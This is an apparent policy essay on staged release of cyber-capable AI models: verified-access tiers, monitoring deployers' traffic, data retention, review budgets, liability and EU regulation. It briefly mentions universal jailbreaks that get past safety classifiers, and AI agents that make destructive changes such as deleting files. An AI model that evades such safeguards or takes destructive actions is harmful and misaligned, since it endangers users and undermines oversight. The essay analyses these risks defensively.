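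Because the classifiers cover every deployer, Anthropic no longer has to trust each one with the model's hacking abilities, provided that the classifiers work.

The evidence that the safeguards work was good but incomplete. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. An outside bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, produced none in over 1,000 hours of testing, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought universal jailbreaks were probably impossible to prevent completely, and aimed to make them slow and difficult enough to catch before anybody used them on a large scale.

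Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months. As late as June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release, and Fable 5 came out a week later. Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months and testing them for weeks, so it may have been waiting for the last results. But it had not said in advance which results would be good enough, so outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had met a fixed standard.

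In August, Anthropic added a stage between Fable and direct use of Mythos. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos in the background and give users only a specific result, such as a suggested patch. Users can't ask the model for an exploit because they can't write to it. The product must still check whose code it is scanning, because a list of unfixed flaws would also help an attacker.

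### Verified access for security work

Fable's restrictions also block many people who defend computer systems for a living. Verified access is meant to help them by loosening the safeguards for users who prove who they are and what work they do.

OpenAI began such a scheme in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from the code's owner or an attacker. A filter has little information to distinguish them, so OpenAI added identity checks. By April it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests.

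OpenAI was deliberately less selective than Anthropic. It wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it preferred objective criteria and automated checks. But it may restrict the more permissive models where it can't see how people use them, particularly through other companies' platforms. OpenAI also tells applicants in *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for what is now called Daybreak, that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

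If 3,000 verified people each had a 0.1% chance of misusing or losing their access in a year, the chance of at least one case would be about 95%. A scheme of this size therefore has to limit what each user can do and notice when something goes wrong.

Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. In October it expanded its own scheme to three tiers and put the Glasswing partners in the highest. The requirements below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

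| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | User limit | Security requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Login with more than a password; API keys replaced at least every seven days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test systems, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Stricter login, background checks, company-controlled devices, controls on outgoing network traffic |
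| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | Everything for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and malware protection |

The user limits address Lindner's point that a partner is a large number of people. Frequent key changes make a stolen key useless within a week. Anthropic also bars members from letting their customers prompt the model directly, since that would reintroduce the risk of a careless integrator. But organisations only have to attest that their security controls are in place, and a company that is careless about security may also be careless about what it attests to.

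### What to test before opening the next stage

Waiting between stages is useful only if the developer learns something that could change its decision about whether to admit the next group. At least four kinds of evidence are relevant to that decision.

Partner security is the easiest to check beforehand. A developer can ask for outside audits and hire people to try to break in through its partners and its own vendors. It should check both the group that already has access and the one it is about to admit, because it can infer little about the next 400 applicants from forty well-protected technology companies.

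The same problem affects evidence about misuse attempts. Glasswing partners had little reason to attack anybody, so two months without misuse would not have shown how the model would fare with the general public. The developer therefore has to arrange its own attacks. In April, Anthropic planned to try new safeguards first on an Opus model that posed less risk, which gave it a chance to see real users' misuse attempts when failures would do less harm.

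Even extensive testing involves far less use than a public release. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million people use a model and one in 10,000 of them spends an hour looking for a way around its safeguards, that adds 10,000 hours. The developer should therefore expect some new failures after release.

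This makes detection time especially important. In the contractor incident, the group had reportedly used the model for two weeks before Bloomberg's story. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it may not have discovered the access itself, though it could have known more than it said. A developer can measure detection time by having a trusted team act as intruders without warning the people who monitor the system. If the team goes unnoticed for two weeks, it would be reckless to admit ten times as many partners.

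The last thing to measure is how much defenders have fixed, and early figures were poor. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75, or about one in seven.

Anthropic gave fair reasons for the low number. Many reports were recent, and some fixes may have gone uncounted because nobody announced them. But it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code did better. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

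Attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed, so a developer that wants to give defenders a head start should count the flaws fixed rather than the flaws found. By that measure, Glasswing was incomplete when Fable 5 came out, and it was still incomplete four months later, in October, when Anthropic (2026) wrote that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. This mattered less for Fable, as long as its classifiers blocked hacking, than it would for a release of Mythos without classifiers.

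### Who gets left out

The most obvious complaint about staged access is that it favours large firms. Glasswing's first partners included several of the world's richest companies, which could already afford good security teams. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) warns that keeping a model fully closed can narrow its defensive benefits and make them depend on a vendor's private decisions about whom to admit. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) raised the complaint before Mythos, arguing that developers often considered how people could misuse a capability but not which defenders could safely adopt it, and so excluded some organisations needlessly.

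It makes sense to start with big software makers because everyone else uses their products. A hospital with no access to Mythos still benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its June partners, a major attack on the partner could affect more than 100 million people. But giving software makers access first doesn't protect software the hospital wrote itself, or systems where it hasn't installed the updates. Lindner expects smaller companies to have the most trouble keeping up with AI-assisted attacks.

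The complaint also conflicts with the need for secure partners. Requiring background checks and managed devices keeps out careless organisations, but it also keeps out careful ones too small to have them. Anthropic's lowest tier is open to individual researchers and volunteer software maintainers, and products that return only a patch can reach people the company wouldn't trust with the model. These measures probably help small organisations more than admitting a few of them to the first group would.

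Giving others a say in the choice would also help, since the developer has customers to please and competitors to worry about. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access. Outside testers could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would shut them out of the next release. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might be best placed to run work like Glasswing in the long term. For now Anthropic chooses the members, although it reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government.

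### How long the head start lasts

Rivals can end a head start at any time by releasing a similar model. While OpenAI was holding back the full GPT-2, students at two universities replicated it, and one group published its version. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that motivated people could reproduce the results whatever OpenAI decided.

Mythos Preview had a slightly longer head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.3 in August, only four months after Glasswing began, though this was one model rather than many and not necessarily as good as Mythos.

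A four-month delay can still be worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 6,000 serious flaws and defenders fix 500 a month. They will have fixed 2,000 by the time a rival's model comes out. Doubling either the delay or the rate of repair would raise that to 4,000. The developer has little control over when rivals release their models, so funding the people who fix flaws is probably a better investment than more secrecy. Anthropic is attempting this with $35 million in credits for open-source security, which it announced the same month that GLM-5.3 came out.

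Some would rather prevent rivals from ending the delay. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes barring unrestricted downloads of the most capable systems. Developers would offer them only through hosted services or controlled agreements, with identity checks, logs and the power to revoke access. This would preserve a head start only if every leading developer complied.

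## Monitoring use through deployers and holding them to a standard

Once a model is widely released, the developer no longer chooses its deployers one at a time. The developer has to identify careless deployers from their traffic and needs a way to make them more careful.

### What reaches the developer

The main clue to who made a request is the user identifier, if the integrator sends one. It is often a scrambled email address or account number, which lets the developer link one person's requests without learning that person's name.

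Before OpenAI blocks an identifier, it may hold back the user's answers while it runs more checks. For suspicious hacking activity, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes human review and warnings before the company cuts off an individual user.

An integrator that sends no user identifiers risks having its whole account blocked. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many developers' models, also warns of this. Even a selfish integrator therefore has a reason to cooperate, since a company with 50,000 paying users would lose a great deal if one of them got it suspended.

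Anthropic has a more detailed option, described in its *User Profiles*, that lets a platform create a record for each person or company it serves, including companies to which it resells Claude. A record can include a country, an account status and a scrambled email address. But the platform supplies these details, and Anthropic does not verify them.

Every identifier depends on the deployer to send it accurately. A careful integrator will do so, but a careless one may send none and a reseller may send false ones. So the developer learns the most about users of the deployers it had the least reason to worry about. It can still treat missing identifiers as a warning sign, as blocked sales were among California's gun retailers.

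Automated classifiers don't have this problem, but they work less well when each request looks harmless, as in the distillation campaigns. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that shows up only across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds coordination across accounts and threats disguised as routine research. To recognise such patterns, someone has to keep earlier requests long enough to compare them with later ones.

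Developers can also watch for accidents. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that looks for AI agents misinterpreting their instructions while handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. It can stop a conversation, but only after a delay, so an agent may already have deleted files. Its coverage also depends on how the integrator has connected to the API. OpenAI tells integrators to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions, but careless integrators tend to ignore such advice.

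### Contracts and clouds that leave gaps

Under a zero-data-retention contract, the developer agrees not to store a customer's prompts and responses. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this. On a cloud platform, the developer may never receive the text. The data available for later analysis therefore varies a good deal by contract, model and host.

| Route | Content stored for monitoring | Who can analyse it |
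|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, standard terms | Prompts and responses, up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's API, zero retention | None, except images that may show child sexual abuse | OpenAI, only as each request arrives |
| Claude Fable on Anthropic's API | All prompts and responses, normally 30 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock | All prompts and responses, up to 30 days | AWS |
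| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Only traffic that a classifier flags, up to 30 days | AWS, by automated analysis |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | None | Nobody, after the response |

The host's name doesn't reliably show who handles the data, either. When a customer uses Claude through Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic handles the data, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, whereas AWS handles it on Bedrock.

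Some monitoring continues under zero retention. Anthropic still keeps the results from its safety classifiers, and it may keep conversations that its systems flag for up to two years. OpenAI applies extra checks to individual cybersecurity requests from zero-retention customers. But text that wasn't flagged at the time is lost, and an investigator would need it to discover that many unremarkable requests were connected.

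OpenAI has to approve each customer for these exemptions, and Microsoft allows changes to its abuse monitoring only for customers that have a Microsoft account team or are in an eligible programme. A new start-up paying by credit card, which is more likely to be the weakest deployer than a large bank is, will therefore usually remain under the standard rules. The gap in monitoring is mostly among companies the developer knows, though if someone stole a key from one of them, investigators would have much less evidence.

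If OpenAI reasonably needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can also notify a customer that a model is no longer eligible for zero retention, then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag.

Anthropic instead sets the rule by model. Its *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days of data retention by default for the Fable and Mythos models on every platform that offers them. Customers with strict privacy obligations can get a temporary exemption, which AWS says lasts through December 31, 2026 on Bedrock.

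A cloud host's retained records only partly make up for what the developer can't see. If one group sends suspicious requests through both Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, and AWS and Anthropic each find a hundred of them, neither company knows that the same group sent all two hundred. The companies could compare warning signals without exchanging whole conversations, but somebody has to arrange that before the misuse happens.

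### Where to spend a fixed review budget

No developer can read everything it stores. Suppose a developer's four integrators handle a total of 10 million conversations a week, and its staff can review 8,000 of them. The simplest plan is to divide the reviews in proportion to traffic, so that an integrator with 90% of the conversations gets 90% of the reviews.

Another plan starts with an app's traffic, as a measure of reach, and multiplies it by five for each of three features: vulnerable users, tools that can act on real systems, and a past incident. So an app for teenagers that has had an incident counts 25 times as much per conversation as an office writing assistant. The multipliers and other figures are invented, including the true rates of serious problems, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

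| Integrator | Conversations a week | Serious problems per 10,000 | Reviews by traffic | Reviews by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office writing assistant | 9,000,000 | 1 | 7,200 | 4,500 |
| Children's homework app | 600,000 | 10 | 480 | 1,500 |
| Coding agent with access to live systems | 300,000 | 10 | 240 | 750 |
| Companion app for teenagers, past incident | 100,000 | 40 | 80 | 1,250 |

If reviewers pick conversations at random within each integrator, they find about 1.8 serious problems a week under the traffic plan and about 7.7 under the risk plan. The chance of finding at least one at the companion app rises from 27% to 99%.

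This somewhat overstates the risk plan's advantage. The aim is usually to get the integrator to fix the problem, and five examples from one app aren't five times as useful as one. If one example is enough for a complete fix, the traffic plan would prevent about 860 of the 2,200 weekly problems on average, and the risk plan about 1,350. The risk plan would therefore prevent 56% more problems for the same money, rather than four times as many.

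For the same reason, the developer shouldn't send every reviewer to the companion app, even though it has the highest rate of problems. The other three integrators account for 1,800 of the 2,200 problems, and those would go unreviewed. The office assistant alone causes 900 because it is so widely used.

The example also counts every serious problem equally. One mistake by a coding agent could take down a hospital's computers, so a multiplier of five for tools may be much too low. A developer will have to guess the weights at first and then revise them based on what the reviewers find.

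The developer should also set aside some reviews for random checks. An integrator with a harmless product and no past incidents would get a low risk score even after a thief had started using its API key. Without random checks, the developer would rarely review integrators with low scores, so it would find few problems among them and conclude that its scores were right.

### False alarms

Classifiers can scan all 10 million conversations, but at that scale even a small error rate produces many false alarms. A classifier that catches 90% of the serious problems and wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand would raise about 12,000 alarms a week, roughly 10,000 of them false. The developer's staff couldn't review all the alarms, let alone do random checks.

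The share of alarms that are genuine would vary by deployer, from 78% at the companion app to 8% at the office assistant. It would be reasonable to act quickly on an alarm from the companion app, but not to suspend someone automatically over one from the office assistant. Risk weights can therefore also guide the response to alarms, although an integrator with a bad score could fairly object if the developer stopped checking the evidence against it.

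Monitoring mistakes harm users. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity checks may sometimes flag legitimate research or defensive work. Its documentation also says the company cannot currently unblock an individual identifier blocked for a high-confidence violation, so a mistaken block would be hard to reverse.

People may also not learn what they did wrong. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a software developer describes getting a warning while building an ordinary business product, and says the reply to an appeal didn't identify the prompt or the rule at issue. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is. There is also a reason to be vague, since a precise explanation would help misusers as much as honest programmers. A human reviewer who can reverse the decision is probably more useful than a detailed explanation.

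### The privacy objection

Storing conversations also creates a risk that a thief will steal them or a curious employee will read them. Most of the people in the records have done nothing wrong, and some are patients or clients who have no agreement with the developer. Williams and colleagues warn that rules making developers responsible for downstream modifications could encourage widespread surveillance, particularly if compliance requires storing chats for long periods.

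Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the 30-day rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". To address this, Anthropic blocks all employees from reading the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it only through a controlled process, such as after an automated flag, and Anthropic says they can't alter the log that records each access. These are good protections against employees snooping, but customers still have to trust Anthropic to run them.

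OpenAI has tried to reduce the need for that trust. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers, and OpenAI's documentation now lists it as an option. Text from zero-retention customers stays in storage they control. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations and send OpenAI only a warning about the kind of activity involved. OpenAI staff don't see the text, even when it is flagged.

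This is a strong reply to the objection, because the developer can find patterns without its employees reading anybody's conversations. But this approach makes mistakes harder to correct. Microsoft cautions that abuse detection may be less accurate without human review. Under OpenAI's system, the customer investigates the alert and decides whether to share the evidence. A hospital would presumably do this properly, but if a deployer was involved in the misuse, OpenAI couldn't rely on it to investigate and would have to decide whether to suspend it based on the warning alone.

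Private processing therefore suits customers whose identity and good faith the developer has already checked. Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would also combine automated monitoring with customer-controlled storage, starting with organisations that can't easily let Anthropic hold their data.

### Contracts and identity checks

Monitoring is useful only if somebody can act on the results. The quickest way to act is through the developer's contract with the deployer. The developer can forbid dangerous uses, require particular safeguards and, without waiting for a court, suspend a deployer that breaks the terms. Most large developers already do some of this.

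Williams and colleagues consider making such practices compulsory. They study people and companies that modify a model by training it further or by building software around it to extend what it can do. They don't cover firms that use a model unmodified, but most of their arguments apply to those firms too.

The main argument for regulating developers is that they are few and have money and expertise. A law could require them to monitor modifications, revoke access when a customer disables safeguards, and test their models with a margin for changes customers are likely to make. That would make good practice at some developers the minimum for all of them, without covering thousands of small firms.

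One drawback is that the regulator can't act directly against a reckless deployer and has to rely on the developer, which earns money from that customer. A developer that fears a penalty may also ban useful modifications, which would strengthen its hold on the market. Williams and colleagues point out that a company could get around the rules by setting up a subsidiary to do the training that the parent is forbidden to do. Hardly any of these duties would be practical for an open model after its release.

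Customer identity checks are one of the duties they discuss. A developer could vet customers before letting them modify a model, and refuse anyone who had broken another developer's rules. Refusing those customers would require a shared register, because otherwise each company would know only about its own bans.

A company of Microsoft's size can afford to check thousands of deployers briefly, though their number is the usual objection to checking them. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year, according to Williams and colleagues. At an hour per organisation, checking all 18,000 would take about ten people a year. The cost becomes serious if there are millions of small accounts or each check takes a week. Developers can limit it by saving thorough checks for customers who want riskier features.

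A more basic limit of identity checks is that they don't show whether a deployer is careful. OpenAI could easily have identified FoloToy, but a company registration certificate would not have shown how FoloToy's teddy bear behaved after ten minutes of conversation. Identity checks help most with people who want to hide, such as resellers' customers, and with making a ban last. For honest but careless firms, the developer would do better to test the product.

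### Rules for hosts

A government could also place duties on companies that host models, such as cloud platforms and model-sharing sites. They are few compared with deployers, and they can remove a model or close an account without knowing who is behind it. Williams and colleagues leave this option for further research.

Hosts know less about a model's purpose than its developer does, and Hugging Face's uneven removals show how much discretion a rule about purpose leaves them. Regulating hosts' actions may be easier than regulating their judgments. A law could require them to answer reports within a fixed time, publish their reasons, and put filters on tools that run on their own machines. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that TC260, a Chinese standards body, recommends that open-model developers and their communities work together to define prohibited uses and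 security obligations more clearly.

### Who should pay for harm

Liability law instead leaves the choice of precautions to companies and makes those liable pay if harm follows. Tort law, which governs compensation for wrongs, imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. Williams and colleagues see two advantages in liability: legislators don't have to foresee every danger, and companies pay only for harm that occurs.

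Varian's case for fining whoever can prevent failures most cheaply also applies to liability. Suppose a toymaker could make its talking toy safe with a $50,000 filter, while the developer would have to spend $2 million changing the model. Without either fix, a 5% chance of a $10 million accident makes the expected harm $500,000. The filter costs much less than that, so it is worth buying, and the toymaker is the obvious party to hold liable.

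However, suppose the toymaker owns only $200,000. It can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is just $10,000, and skipping the filter saves it money. This is a particular problem for the weakest deployers, which are often small. One solution is compulsory insurance. Another is to make the developer liable for what the toymaker can't pay. The developer would then face an expected loss of $490,000 and have a strong reason to insist on the filter before supplying the model. But it might also refuse to serve small firms.

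Contracts can undo the intended allocation of liability. Williams and colleagues note that a developer's terms may include an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. A developer with enough bargaining power could use one to pass its liability back to the toymaker, but the indemnity would be worth no more than the toymaker's $200,000.

Victims also have to prove that a lack of care caused the harm, yet they rarely know how a model works or which safeguards a deployer switched off. Courts develop the rules slowly. Williams and colleagues suggest that legislators could presume responsibility in some cases, so that the company would have to show it wasn't at fault. Liability is therefore a useful supplement for accidents caused by identifiable companies, but it will do little to deter criminals, who already risk prison.

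### Regulating deployers directly

Direct regulation would let a public authority act against a dangerous deployer when the developer won't. Well-meaning firms would also learn what the authority expects of them. Even from a simple registration requirement, regulators could find out who is modifying models and how, which nobody knows well now.

The drawback is that deployers are numerous and varied. Fixed compliance costs weigh most on small companies, some of which would leave the market or risk enforcement by not complying. They may also lack the model access needed for a proper safety test. If thousands of firms suddenly had to produce detailed safety arguments, there might not be enough qualified people to write or check them.

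Williams and colleagues therefore propose regulating only some modifications. A company or person would be in scope if they knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards of a model that was already regulated. Other modifications would count if there was reason to think they had created an unacceptable risk. Anyone in scope would have to register and then show either that the risk remained acceptable or that new protections dealt with it.

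They recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties on developers, and turning to direct regulation only if modified models go on causing enough harm. This order makes sense for honest companies, whose problems often come from ignorance. It is less convincing for people who strip out safeguards to commit crimes, since they won't register whether or not the law requires it. Mandatory registration would still be of some use, because an authority could penalise an uploader for failing to register without having to prove what anybody did with the model.

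### How the EU divides the duties

The EU's AI Act assigns duties mainly by role. The provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, must document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

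Somebody who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission set the usual threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few people will reach it, because research that Williams and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the computing power of the original training. Removing a model's refusals also takes far less than a third. The threshold therefore covers companies that make a model much more capable, but not most of those that make it less safe.

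The Act defines a "deployer" as a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally. An integrator that sells a chatbot under its own name is usually the provider of an AI system. The heaviest duties on both apply to high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, and start later than the rules for models. Deployers in those areas must follow the system's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and keep logs. The duties for an ordinary chatbot are much lighter, chiefly making sure users know they are talking to a machine.

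Open models get a partial exemption. If the licence is free and open and the weights are public, the provider can skip most of the technical documentation. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so developers of the strongest open models have the same testing and risk-reduction duties as their closed competitors.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and order a provider to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are aimed at model providers, while national authorities supervise most deployers. An order to withdraw an open model would stop only its official distribution.

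Britain has no equivalent general law, but it has gone further in one narrow area. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material, as Williams and colleagues note. The offence doesn't depend on a person's place in the supply chain or how much computing power they used. It is workable because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to own such a model. A similar ban on models that can write exploits would criminalise the security teams that need them.

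### Deployers abroad and deployers without names

A duty can apply to someone on paper and still have no practical effect. The table compares how far each approach reaches.

| Approach | Deployer abroad | Anonymous deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and suspension | Yes, while it relies on the developer's hosted model | The developer can close the account, but the person may return |
| Identity checks | Yes, though foreign records may be harder to verify | Keeps out people who won't identify themselves, but not those using a false identity |
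| Rules for hosts | Yes, if the host is within the regulator's reach | Yes, for copies on the host's machines |
| Liability | Only if the victim can enforce a judgment where the deployer has assets | No, until someone identifies the deployer |
| EU AI Act | Often, if it sells in the EU or people there use its system's output | Hardly, and purely personal use does not make someone a deployer |
| Criminal offence | Usually needs the other country's help | Only once the police identify the person |

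Suspension has the widest practical reach because it needs no cooperation from the deployer or its government. OpenAI cut off FoloToy, on the other side of the world, in a day. A European regulator would have taken much longer, and would first have had to establish that the toy was on sale in Europe.

The EU can regulate foreign model providers more easily than foreign deployers. The Act applies to these providers when they put a model on the EU market, and most must appoint a representative there. A large developer also risks losing European customers. A small overseas website that runs an altered open model may have no office, representative or bank account in Europe, so regulators would have to act against its host or payment company.

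Someone who runs a copy of the model at home for personal use has no contract that the developer can suspend and no host that can remove it. Criminal law still applies to what they do with the model, but the police usually find out only after someone has been harmed.
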